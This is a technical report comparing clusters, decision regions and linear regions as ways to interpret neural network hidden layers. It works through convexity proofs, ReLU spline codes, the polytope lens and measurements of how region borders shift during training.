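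Shea's procedure drops misclassified inputs before looking for clusters. Azhar's does not need to, because an input's decision region depends on the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Azhar gives the example of a hypothetical network with ten inputs in two classes. One input of the second class produces a point on the first class's side of the boundary, so the network misclassifies it. This error does not change the regions, and Azhar uses mutual information to determine what each one represents.

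Azhar then applied the method to three sets of networks with different architectures. In some networks the boundaries separated the input classes cleanly, while in others some activation points lay in the wrong region. Townsend reports that the method assigned content to the regions in both cases, which shows that it tolerates errors. But this is weak evidence that decision regions are the right vehicles, because any classifier has decision regions.

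Azhar also describes decision regions as, "in a sense", clusters of points that reliably signal a class of input. This can mislead, because a decision region can contain almost no points, or several clusters with wide gaps between them.

### More than two classes

With many classes, the usual readout calculates one score per class, and the highest score wins. The score for class *i* is *w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ, where *h* is the activation point, *w*ᵢ is the list of weights leading to that class's output unit, and *b*ᵢ is its bias. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. Class *i* beats or ties with another class *j* when

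(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)·*h* + *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ ≥ 0.

The decision region of class *i* is the set of points that satisfy this inequality for every other class *j*. Each inequality defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the region is the overlap of these half-spaces. With *K* classes, a region has at most *K* − 1 flat faces. It often has fewer because some of the other classes' regions don't border it.

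Many classifiers convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This leaves the regions unchanged, because the class with the highest score also gets the highest probability.

The example network fits this scheme if class A has weights (2, 3) and bias 0.3 while class B has weights (−2, −3) and bias −0.3. The inequality for A becomes 4*h*₁ + 6*h*₂ + 0.6 ≥ 0, and its boundary is the same line as before. A third class with zero weights and a bias of 0.55 would score 0.55 everywhere, so it would have the highest score wherever A and B both score below 0.55. This is the undecided band for thresholds of ±0.5, so the band can be treated as the decision region of a class called "neither".

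Some networks have output units that make separate classifications. Cottrell's face network, for instance, indicated both whether a picture showed a face and whether the face was male. Each unit divides the hidden space independently, so its regions overlap with those of the other units. Townsend notes that the overlaps are also polytopes, so a network can have more polytopes than input classes.

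### Convexity at the last hidden layer

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, while a ring and a crescent are not. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) prove in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that the decision regions of a softmax readout are convex in the last hidden layer.

To prove this, suppose *h* and *h*′ both belong to class *i*. A point on the line segment between them has the form *th* + (1 − *t*)*h*′, where *t* is between 0 and 1. Because scores are affine, the lead of class *i* over a rival *j* at this point is *t* times its lead at *h* plus (1 − *t*) times its lead at *h*′. Neither lead is negative, so their weighted average isn't either. This holds for every rival, so the whole segment belongs to class *i*.

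The average of any number of points in a region therefore also lies in that region. If a network classifies two photographs as cats, it also classifies every weighted average of their final hidden-layer activations as a cat. The region is a single piece with no holes, even if the activations in it form separate clusters.

This guarantee holds only within a single network. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out that each network's last-layer weights determine its regions, so two separately trained networks have no common region in which to average their activations. Averaging activations from the two networks can therefore produce a point that neither network classifies as expected, even if both activations came from cat inputs.

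Convexity also depends on whether the network's labels or the true labels define the region. The points that a network classifies as cats lie in a convex region that contains no point it classifies differently. This may not hold for the points of all photographs that actually show cats, because some of them may be on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

Combining classes can produce a region that isn't convex. The overlap of two convex regions is convex, so "a face and male" stays convex, but a union such as "a cat or a dog" may not. For example, if a classifier had one score for each speech sound in NETtalk, each vowel would have a convex region, but the region for all vowels together might not be convex.

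The proof holds for any weights, including random ones, so convex regions in a classifier's last hidden layer are not evidence that it has learned anything.

### How convexity fails in earlier layers

The proof doesn't apply to earlier layers, because their activity passes through more nonlinear units before it reaches the readout. For example, it fails for a tiny network in which one unit with activation *x* feeds two ReLU units, whose activations are *u* = ReLU(*x*) and *v* = ReLU(−*x*). The network outputs A if *u* + *v* is greater than 1, and B otherwise.

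If *x* is positive, *u* equals *x* and *v* is zero. If *x* is negative, *u* is zero and *v* equals −*x*. In both cases, *u* + *v* is the absolute value of *x*.

| *x* | *u* | *v* | *u* + *v* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | A |

In the layer with *u* and *v*, class A's region is the half-space where *u* + *v* > 1, which is convex. One layer back, class A's region has two separate pieces, *x* < −1 and *x* > 1. The points −2 and 2 are both in class A, but their midpoint, 0, is in class B. Averaging class A activations in the earlier layer could therefore give a class B activation.

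The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that a ReLU classifier's readout divides each linear region into convex pieces, at most one per class, and that a class's decision region is the union of its pieces. In the tiny network, *x* has two linear regions, one on each side of zero, and class A gets one piece from each. The survey also reports that a decision region in the input space can be disconnected only if at least one layer has more units than the input. The tiny network meets this condition because it has one input and two ReLU units. The same reasoning applies to a hidden layer if we treat that layer as the input to the rest of the network.

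A region can be in one piece without being convex. Suppose a layer has activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the network answers A when ReLU(*h*₁) + ReLU(*h*₂) > 1 and B otherwise. The points (2, −5) and (−5, 2) are both in class A, and a path through (2, 2) connects them within that class. Their midpoint, (−1.5, −1.5), is in class B. No layer here has more than two units, so limited width rules out separate pieces but not non-convex regions.

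### Measurements across the layers of trained networks

Convexity can fail before the last hidden layer, so measuring it in earlier layers is informative. Tětková and colleagues had a reason from cognitive science to do this. Peter Gärdenfors, who developed the theory of conceptual spaces, proposed that natural human concepts correspond to convex regions in a space of similarities. If a concept is convex, anything between two known examples is also an example, so a learner can generalise from few cases.

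The team devised two scores. For the Euclidean score, they took pairs of activation points that the model assigned to the same class and placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them. They then ran these points through the remaining layers and calculated the share assigned to that class. For the graph score, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and followed these links to find the shortest route between two points of the same class. The score is the share of the route's intermediate points that belong to that class. It is 1 if a link joins the pair directly and 0 if no route exists.

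They applied both scores to models for five kinds of data. Each model was pretrained on data without the class labels. To get its decision regions, they trained a linear readout and kept all the other weights fixed. They compared these regions with those of a fine-tuned model, in which training on the class labels had also changed the earlier weights. As a baseline for the graph score, they assigned class labels to the points at random.

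| Data | Classes | Accuracy with only the readout trained | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Graph score with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% | 0.1% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% | 25% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% | 69% | 5% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 12–13% |

All the graph scores were well above the random baselines, and fine-tuning generally raised both the graph and Euclidean scores. In the pretrained movement model, the Euclidean score rose from about 80% in the first layer measured to 100% in the last. In the pretrained text model, the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network, while the graph score stayed roughly level. The final graph score for blood cells was 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after it.

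The Euclidean score of 100% in the last layer follows from the proof, so only the earlier layers provide evidence. The random labels are also an easy baseline to beat. Shuffling labels destroys any connection between a point's position and its class, whereas even an untrained network usually puts neighbouring points in the same class. The same models with random weights would be a stricter baseline. The increase after fine-tuning is better evidence that training affects convexity, because it comes from comparing two versions of the same model.

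The regions in the pretrained models also depend on a readout that the researchers added. Before they added it, the photograph model had no output units for the 1,000 classes, so it had no decision regions for them. A different readout on the same hidden layers would have produced different regions. The scores for these models therefore depend on both the hidden layers and a readout that had no effect on how those layers were trained.

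Graph scores below 100% in the last layer don't contradict the proof, because the two scores measure different things. A convex region can contain several groups of activation points that have no links between them, or whose links run through points of another class. Tětková and colleagues suggest that such separate groups explain the result for wrist movements. The correlation between the two scores across classes was 0.57, so they are related but far from interchangeable.

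The team also tested whether convexity before fine-tuning predicts how well a model later recognises a class. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, each with a margin of 0.06. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between classes, although Tětková and colleagues call the association strong. Jensen (2025), in *peeking inside ai brains machines learn like us*, a university announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Communications*, states that more convex regions make a model better at learning a specialist task. The 2023 figures support a much weaker tendency, and they don't show that convexity causes better learning, because classes that are easy to tell apart might have both convex regions and high accuracy.

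Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) later compared convexity with human judgements in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*. In vision transformers, a common type of image model, they found that convexity correlated with agreement between models and people on tasks such as choosing the odd one out of three pictures. Agreement was highest in the middle layers. According to the 2024 version of the study, the correlation in higher layers could be strongly positive or strongly negative. A highly convex region therefore doesn't necessarily match a human concept.

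### Measurements in the input space

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether decision regions have holes in the input space, the layer furthest from the readout. Fawzi and colleagues had already shown that nearly straight paths within a region often connect images of the same predicted class. But connecting paths do not rule out holes, because a ring-shaped region also has paths between all its points.

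For each test, Swaminathan and Akgün chose four images that a classifier put in the same class and joined them into a loop that stayed in the class. They tried to fill the loop with a surface that also stayed in the class, starting with simple blends of the four images. Where part of the surface left the class, they divided that part into smaller patches and moved the points that were outside the class back into it. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

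As a control, they ran the procedure on an artificial region with a known hole. The procedure correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel on their distance scale, but it missed smaller holes. The result is therefore good evidence against large holes around the tested loops, but not against small ones or holes elsewhere.

The first surface, made only of blends, stayed within the class for 6.5% to 41.5% of the loops, depending on the classifier. In a convex region it would always stay within the class, so many of these input regions are not convex, even though every tested loop could be filled.

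The team also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They filled all 2,000 loops for the trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 for the untrained ones. The other 643 may still be fillable with more effort. On average, 82% of the sampled points on the first surface belonged to the right class in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the untrained ones. The team had to adjust the untrained networks' scores to make the comparison, so training may not account for the whole difference.

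### Regions without training and without inputs

One of the untrained networks put all 10,000 test images into a single class, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average score to spread the images over more classes. Without this step, that network's readout would still have divided its last hidden layer into convex regions, but every test image would have been in the same one. That region's convexity score would probably have been close to 100%, because the network would almost always have assigned blends of its points to the same class.

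The example network would still cut the square into two convex regions if its weights of 2 and 3 were replaced with −0.5 and 0.2. Since decision regions exist without any learning, an analyst who associates one with a class has to show that inputs of that class fall into it and other inputs mostly do not. This match should hold for new inputs as well as training examples, and it should be clearly closer than in an untrained copy of the network.

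Decision regions also cover space that no input reaches. In the example network, the point (−0.9, 0.9) has a score of 1.2 and an output of 0.83, so it belongs to class A. But it is far from all the recorded points, and the nearest labelled one, B1, is 1.6 away. An undecided band doesn't solve this, because it excludes points near the boundary rather than points far from the data. Moving straight away from the boundary makes the output stronger, even where there are no activation points.

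The earlier layers can make some points impossible to reach. In the tiny ReLU network, *x* = −2 produces the point (0, 2) and *x* = 2 produces (2, 0). Their midpoint, (1, 1), lies in class A, as the proof requires, but no value of *x* produces it because *u* and *v* are never both positive. The Euclidean score has the same limitation, since it tests blended points without checking whether any input could produce them. The graph score avoids this by using only recorded points.

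## Finding regions from which units are switched on

Linear regions depend on which ReLU units after a hidden layer are switched on, whereas decision regions depend only on the network's final answer.

### Three ReLU units and seven regions

The example network has no ReLU units. Suppose that its two tanh units now feed three ReLU units, which feed the output (the weights are invented):

- *u*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + 0.1)
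- *u*₂ = ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂)
- *u*₃ = ReLU(*h*₂ + 0.5)
- score = *u*₁ − *u*₂ + *u*₃ − 0.2

The first ReLU unit is on wherever *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than −0.1, which is one side of a straight line. In a space with more axes, this border is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The unit's weights set the hyperplane's tilt, and changing the unit's bias shifts the hyperplane.

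The three lines cross one another inside the square and divide it into seven linear regions. Black and colleagues label each region with a spline code, which has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

| Input | Totals before ReLU | Spline code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.8, 0.1, 1.3 | 111 | 2.8 |
| A2 | 1.8, −0.1, 1.4 | 101 | 3.0 |
| B1 | −1.5, −0.2, −0.2 | 000 | −0.2 |
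| B2 | −1.6, 0.1, −0.4 | 010 | −0.3 |
| New input | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 111 | 0.1 |

Three units have eight possible codes, but no point has the code 100. If the second and third units are off, *h*₁ is at most *h*₂ and *h*₂ is at most −0.5, so *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at most −1 and the first unit must be off too. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which two ReLU units have parallel borders and so produce three regions rather than four.

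To find the affine map that applies inside a region, Sattelberg and colleagues replace every unit that is off with zero and every unit that is on with its total, and then multiply out. For code 111, this gives

(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + 0.1) − (*h*₁ − *h*₂) + (*h*₂ + 0.5) − 0.2 = 3*h*₂ + 0.4.

For code 101, the same steps give *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 0.4. For code 000, the score is −0.2 everywhere.

Linear regions need not match clusters or decision regions. A1 and A2 are only 0.14 apart, but the second unit's border runs between them, so they are in different linear regions. A1 and the new input are 1.20 apart but share a code. An affine map can also change sign within its region. The point (0.5, −0.3) has code 111 too, but its score is −0.5, so the network puts it in class B.

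Some papers define "linear region" slightly differently. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls the set of points with one code an activation region and reserves "linear region" for a connected area where the network computes one affine map. Several activation regions can merge into one such area, for example if a whole later layer is off in all of them. An activation region is always convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces, but a merged area may not be. With typical weights, there are nearly as many of these connected areas as activation regions. This report continues to use "linear region" for the set of points with one code.

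### How later layers bend the borders

A ReLU unit in a later layer receives the outputs of earlier ReLU units, so its total is a different affine function in each region those units define. Its border is straight within each region and can bend where it crosses into another.

For example, suppose another ReLU unit receives the score above as its total. Its border runs level from the left edge of the square, at *h*₂ = −0.3, to the point (−0.3, −0.3), where it meets the second unit's border. It then rises with a slope of one half until it meets the first unit's border at about (0.03, −0.13), and runs level again to the right edge. Hanin and Rolnick prove that borders bend this way in ReLU networks of any depth, apart from exceptional choices of weights. Each region remains convex because every bend lies on another unit's border.

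### Comparing codes

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of places where they differ. It is 1 between A1 (111) and A2 (101), and 3 between A1 and B1 (000). Neighbouring regions normally differ in one unit, so their affine maps differ only by that unit's contribution. Black and colleagues infer that points with similar codes should undergo similar transformations, provided no unit has unusually large weights.

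This proviso matters because Hamming distance counts every unit equally. If the weight from the third ReLU unit to the output were 0.01 instead of 1, the unit's border would hardly affect the score, but crossing it would still add 1 to the distance. Hamming distance can also miss borders, because a straight path may cross a unit's bent border twice and leave the unit in the same state at both ends.

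A code can cover one later layer or several. A code that covers more layers describes more of activity's route through the network and divides the space more finely.

### How many linear regions there are

For one layer of ReLU units, the maximum number of regions follows from adding the borders one at a time. In a plane, the first line makes two regions out of one. The second line crosses the first, which cuts it into two pieces, and each piece splits an existing region. The *n*th line therefore adds at most *n* regions, and ten lines give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56. In *d* dimensions, *n* units give at most

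C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

regions, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units out of *n*. For ten units in a plane this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, far below the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes. When there are no more units than dimensions, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so every code can occur.

The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. Telgarsky constructed a network of 3*n* + 4 units whose output zigzags with 2ⁿ teeth, so 34 units give 1,024 teeth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) proves that the number of regions a transformer can have also grows exponentially with depth. Transformers are the architecture behind most language models.

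Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added a little random noise to the weights of Telgarsky's network, and most of the teeth disappeared. They proved that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. For a line to cross many more regions, a unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly along it, so its total would have to cross zero many times. Random weights rarely produce this, and training doesn't seem to either. In networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line dipped early in training and then recovered, but stayed close to the number of units.

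Hanin and Rolnick estimate that the number of regions in a plane is about half the square of the number of units. A network with three layers of 32 units should therefore have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and it had about that many before training. When they trained such networks to memorise random labels, a task where more regions should help, the number rose by no more than a small constant factor.

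Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* that the regions also have simple shapes, with few faces compared with the number of units. They explain that a region can gain many faces only if the borders of several later units meet inside it, which is unlikely when the region is small.

The regions are "few" only relative to an enormous maximum. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate grows with the number of units, n, raised to the power of the input dimension, and it is no lower than 2ⁿ when the dimension exceeds n. The InceptionV1 layer that Black and colleagues studied has 40,768 dimensions, so it could still have far too many regions to list. Because the counts change little during training, the number of regions alone is also poor evidence of learning. Any effect of training is more likely to appear in where the borders lie.

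### The polytope lens

The geometry was known long before anyone used it to interpret large networks. Black and colleagues credit Nair and Hinton with describing it in 2010, and Srivastava and colleagues with clustering the codes of a small digit-recognition network. Black and colleagues proposed the polytope lens, which treats linear regions as a basic unit for describing what a network has learned.

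One of their reasons was that moving along a direction can have different effects at different distances. In a purely linear network without biases, doubling a layer's activity would double every class score and leave the predicted class unchanged. But when Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activity that a picture of a cougar produced in InceptionV1, the prediction changed to "cheetah". Scaling can switch later units on or off, which changes the affine map the network applies.

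Black and colleagues did not claim that every linear region has its own meaning. They suggested that a feature corresponds to a group of neighbouring regions with similar affine maps, and they made three predictions:

1. A direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning.
2. Borders are denser between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with the same meaning.
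3. Dense borders mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning.

#### Clusters of activations and codes

To test the first prediction, they used HDBSCAN to cluster activation points from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Most clusters had a single theme. InceptionV1 had clusters for particular kinds of animal, and the later layers of GPT-2 small had clusters for DNA strings and specific emotional states.

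They then clustered spline codes from GPT-2 small by Hamming distance, and these clusters also had recognisable themes. One cluster in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", while clusters in later layers contained decimal points, spans of time, or different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. A code doesn't record how strongly each unit is active, but it retains a good deal of information about the activation point's position because it confines the point to one region.

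These clusters support the prediction only indirectly. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activity in any network whose output changes gradually, so someone who favours directions over regions would also expect compact clusters with one theme. A sharper test would be to take a direction with several meanings and check whether each meaning occupies its own interval along that direction.

Black and colleagues also looked for meaningful directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation pattern as a sum of a fixed set of non-negative patterns. They found 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 small, most of which appeared to have a single meaning. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all of a layer's regions. This counts against a strong version of the lens, in which meaning always changes from region to region.

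#### Border density between classes

For the second prediction, Black and colleagues estimated border density in InceptionV1 by dividing the Hamming distance between two points' codes by the Euclidean distance between the points. They divided by distance because images of different classes are usually further apart, and would have more borders between them for that reason alone. In the small example, the density is 3/2.34 ≈ 1.3 between A1 and B1 but 1/0.14 ≈ 7 between A1 and A2, the reverse of the prediction. With only three units, one border that happens to separate two close points dominates the result, so the measure needs many units and many pairs.

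In the trained network, density was slightly lower for pairs of images from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*t*-test, *t* = −14.7), but that doesn't make it large, and Black and colleagues describe it as small. The difference increased towards the output, as they expected, because later layers carry more information about the class. When they moved gradually from one image's activity to another's, density tended to peak where the predicted class changed, but this trend was weak.

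The difference between classes was absent in an untrained copy of the network, which suggests that training produced it. But the untrained copy may be a poor baseline, because Black and colleagues noticed in their scaling test that its activity converged on the same output even for different inputs. A network that largely erases the differences between images is unlikely to show a difference between classes, so an untrained network without this problem would make a better comparison.

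#### The scaling test

The third prediction was only partly correct. Black and colleagues weakened or strengthened the activity that an image produced in an earlier layer of InceptionV1, and recorded the border density and the class scores. When they weakened the activity, the density peaked about halfway to the origin, where all activations are zero. The peak also appeared for random directions, but not in the untrained network. When they strengthened the activity, the density fell, yet the predicted class still changed many times. Dense borders therefore seemed to mark only an inner limit.

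The small example shows that the predicted class can change without crossing a border between regions. Doubling the new input's activations moves it from (0.1, −0.1) to (0.2, −0.2). All three ReLU units stay on, but the score 3*h*₂ + 0.4 falls from 0.1 to −0.2, so the predicted class changes from A to B. Such changes within a region could be common far from the origin, where a long step may cross few borders.

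### When different activity has identical effects

Some differences within a linear region have no effect on the rest of the network. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, call two inputs colliding examples if they produce the same activity at some layer. All later activity, including the network's output, is then the same too.

Two points in one layer produce the same activity in the next ReLU layer when every unit that is on has the same total for both points and every other unit is off for both, however negative its total. Each unit that is on therefore removes at most one dimension from the set of points that produce the same activity, while each unit that is off only bounds the set. Li and colleagues prove that if *k* units are on and the earlier layer has *d* dimensions, with *k* less than *d*, this set is convex and has at least *d* − *k* dimensions.

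In the small example, B1 has code 000, so no unit is on and B1 collides with every other point in the triangular region around it. All of these points give (0, 0, 0) in the ReLU layer and a score of −0.2. B2 has one unit on, so it collides with the other points on a line segment along which *h*₁ − *h*₂ stays at 0.1. A2 has two units on and collides with no other point.

Li and colleagues also call these convex collision sets polytopes, but they are usually smaller than linear regions. All points in a linear region go through the same affine map, and those in a collision set also have the same output. Shea's radical proposal treats all the patterns in a cluster as the same item. The patterns in a collision set are literally the same for the later layers, which receive identical input from each of them.

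To look for such sets in trained networks, Li and colleagues searched for images that produced nearly the same activity as a target image. In a network with 96.6% test accuracy, one target was a handwritten 7. Starting from a different digit, they found five images that clearly were not 7s, then made 2,000 random blends of the five. The network classified every blend as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0. They obtained similar results with VGG-16, a larger network for photographs. In one case, they started from a photograph of a church and matched the activity produced by an image of a cleaver. The network classified all the blends as cleavers, with an average confidence of about 0.8.

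These collisions were approximate, because the search made the activity similar rather than identical. They still show that inputs that look obviously different to a person can produce similar activity in the network. Li and colleagues point out that collision sets arise from the ReLU function, so training on other data can change their size but can't in general remove them. Something similar happens with tanh when the totals are large.

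### The objection that linear regions are mostly noise

The online essay *On polytopes* argues that the shapes of individual linear regions contain little information about what a network has learned. It compares a ReLU network to someone who draws a sine curve with short straight lines. If the person chooses the break points at random, the drawing may be good, but the length of any one line reveals almost nothing about the curve, because another equally good drawing would have different break points.

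The essay also argues that listing all the regions is infeasible. Even a single layer that applies ReLU separately to each of *d* coordinates creates 2ᵈ regions. For the 40,768 dimensions of the InceptionV1 layer, that number has more than 12,000 digits, so even an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of regions is far too slow.

The second argument rules out a complete map, but not the methods of Black and colleagues. Computing a recorded point's code takes a single pass through the network, and comparing two codes takes one more step.

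The first argument is stronger. According to *On polytopes*, useful results about linear regions come from averages, especially border density, a rough measure of curvature. A network needs many short straight pieces where its output bends sharply and few where it is nearly flat. If the paper is right, an analyst could study the curvature directly and ignore the regions. Sattelberg and colleagues provide some support for this view. When they clustered similar affine maps in digit-recognition networks and replaced each cluster with a single map, the networks kept much of their performance, which suggests that many borders make little difference.

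The objection applies only partly to Black and colleagues' proposal, because they look for meaning in groups of neighbouring regions. But a smooth description could also identify a neighbourhood where the network responds similarly to different inputs. To show that linear regions add something to a smooth description, a researcher would need a result that depends on which units switch at a border and that curvature alone does not predict.

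In the comments on *On polytopes*, one commenter argues that piecewise linear functions arise naturally as solutions to optimisation problems, and that any ReLU network is the difference of two convex piecewise linear functions, which are easier to analyse. The same commenter agrees that a probabilistic treatment is probably important. Another suggests recording how much the slope changes at each border as well as where the border is, because some borders count fully towards Hamming distance but hardly affect the score. The essay's author answers that density already approximates the second derivative, and that ReLU is an incidental choice because other activation functions work at least as well for most problems. They disagree largely about which mathematics will prove useful, and neither side offers an experiment that would settle it.

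### How borders move during training

The best evidence that borders reflect learning comes from *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* by Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024). To measure border density around an input, they moved a short distance both ways along each of 25 perpendicular directions, which gave 50 surrounding points. They then counted the units that were on for some of these points and off for others.

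The density of regions around the data usually fell at first, then rose until the network had fitted the training examples, and fell again much later. In one experiment, a network with four layers of 200 units trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for 100,000 steps. The final fall began after roughly 10,000 steps, about when the network began to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes.

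The density of borders also fell around randomly chosen points, so the borders must have become concentrated elsewhere. Humayun and colleagues calculated the exact borders on flat slices through three training images and found them concentrated near the boundary between classes. Large regions with few borders surrounded the training images.

Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of regions hardly changes, which is compatible with this because borders can move while their number stays about the same. Their digit-recognition runs may also have been too short to show the last phase, since they lasted 20 passes through the data, or about 9,400 steps for the standard set of 60,000 images and batches of 128.

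*On polytopes* accepts Humayun and colleagues' result but explains it by curvature. In its analogy, small magnets are glued to a loose trampoline, and a large magnet underneath pulls some down and pushes others up. At first each magnet makes its own bump. Later, neighbouring magnets of the same kind form a plateau, and the sheet bends mainly at the plateaus' edges. Similarly, a classifier that gives steady answers within each class must change steeply between classes. Both explanations predict that borders gather near the class boundary, so the finding shows that border density contains information, but not that individual regions do.

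Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activity during training, pulls borders towards the training data. With it, the migration was weaker, and in a network trained on the full ImageNet collection, density kept rising with no sign of migration. The version of InceptionV1 that Black and colleagues used includes batch normalisation, which may be one reason they found such a small difference between classes. Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why the migration comes so late. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) theoretically relates the local density of regions to how much the network's output varies over the input space.

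Humayun and colleagues measured borders in the input space, and their results need not carry over to the activation space of a hidden layer.

### Why most language models have no exact linear regions

A network has linear regions only if each unit is either fully on or fully off and the rest of the network is affine. Most language models break these conditions in three ways.

**Smooth activation functions.** GPT-2 and many later models use GELU or a similar smooth relative of ReLU. GELU multiplies a total by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that total. A total of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.35, and a total of −0.5 gives about −0.15, where ReLU would give zero. The curve has no corners or straight sections, so it doesn't divide the space into regions with one affine map each. Black and colleagues' codes for GPT-2 small therefore record which totals were positive but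 don't mark off exact linear regions.

A soft code can replace the ones and zeros with probabilities. A unit with a total of 0.5 would then be 69% on, and its output would be a weighted average of its on and off outputs. Neighbouring regions blend into one another, but an analyst can still compare codes. Humayun and colleagues found similar changes in density during training with GELU as with ReLU, so that result does not require exact borders.

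**Attention.** In a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text. It computes a weight for each position from products of activations at different positions, then multiplies other activations by those weights. Products of activations are not affine, even if every other unit is a ReLU. Black and colleagues left open how to extend the lens to attention. Holding the attention weights fixed makes this step linear, but the resulting regions apply only to those weights. With a single token, the only position always has a weight of 1, so the problem does not arise. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent attempt to apply this kind of geometry to language models.

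**Normalisation.** Transformer blocks usually rescale an activation vector to a standard size before processing it. The common method RMSNorm divides the vector by the square root of its mean squared activation, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become about (0.85, 1.13). This division is not affine, and it means that lengthening a vector never changes which units in the block are on. Each region therefore extends outwards from the origin like a cone, and if the units have no biases, its borders lie on hyperplanes through the origin.

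A cone-shaped region is close to a set of directions, so normalisation may lead a model to store information in a vector's direction rather than its length. The nonlinearities still matter, because a change of direction can switch units on or off. Each block also adds its output to the original, unscaled vector, so the vector's length still affects how far the block can turn it.

### Recent uses and replacements

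Exact linear regions remain useful where researchers need guarantees. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) encodes each ReLU as either on or off. Once a code fixes the state of every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which a computer can check exactly. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses the inequalities that bound a region to explain the network's outputs there.

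Mathematicians are still working out which codes can occur. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) studies networks without biases and counts a code only if its region has the full dimension of the space, which leaves out codes that occur only along borders. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) measures each region's volume, elongation and number of borders in networks that learn without labels.

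*REALM* (2026) merges linear regions into a small number of "regimes", within which the network is approximately affine, and fits a simple model to each. The resulting description is short enough to read, but somewhat less accurate than one that covers each region separately.

Shafran and colleagues use regions without borders. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, describes a language model's activation points as overlapping Gaussian clouds, each with a centre and ten directions along which its points mainly vary. A point belongs to each cloud with some probability, so the method works with any activation function. It learns the clouds from recorded activity without using the later weights, which makes it closer to clustering than to the polytope lens. In Gemma-2-2B, more of the clouds became narrow as their number increased, often covering a single word in different contexts. In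 Llama-3.1-8B, most stayed broad even with 32,000 clouds, and covered themes such as films or emotions.

Mechanistic interpretability as a whole has not adopted linear regions as its basic unit. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives directions and low-dimensional manifolds (smooth curved surfaces in activation space) as examples of how models encode concepts.

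## Choosing between clusters, decision regions and linear regions

The three methods can divide the same hidden layer quite differently because they use different information. The table compares them for a ReLU classifier that predicts the class with the highest score.

| | Clusters | Decision regions | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the boundaries | Gaps between recorded points, plus the clustering method | The weights and biases after the layer, plus any thresholds | The weights and biases of the later ReLU units |
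| Inputs needed to draw them | Yes | No | No |
| Coverage of empty space | Usually none, though k-means covers everything | Complete | Complete |
| Sharpness of boundaries | Often vague | Sharp | Sharp with ReLU, blurred with GELU |
| Number of regions | The analyst's choice or the method's estimate | At most one per class, possibly in several pieces | Can grow exponentially with depth |
| A new input | Joins a cluster or counts as noise | Gets a class, or falls in an undecided band | Gets a code, possibly one that no earlier input had |

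The space between clusters may be empty only because the analyst has not tried inputs that produce activations there. Townsend fed sets of 100 to 100,000 random inputs to a network that had learned to classify five colours with two hidden units. The resulting activations appeared to span the whole activation space, although they were denser near its edges. A map of clusters can therefore leave out positions that the network can reach. The result doesn't show that the original clusters were wrong, because the random inputs may not correspond to the spectrum of any real surface.

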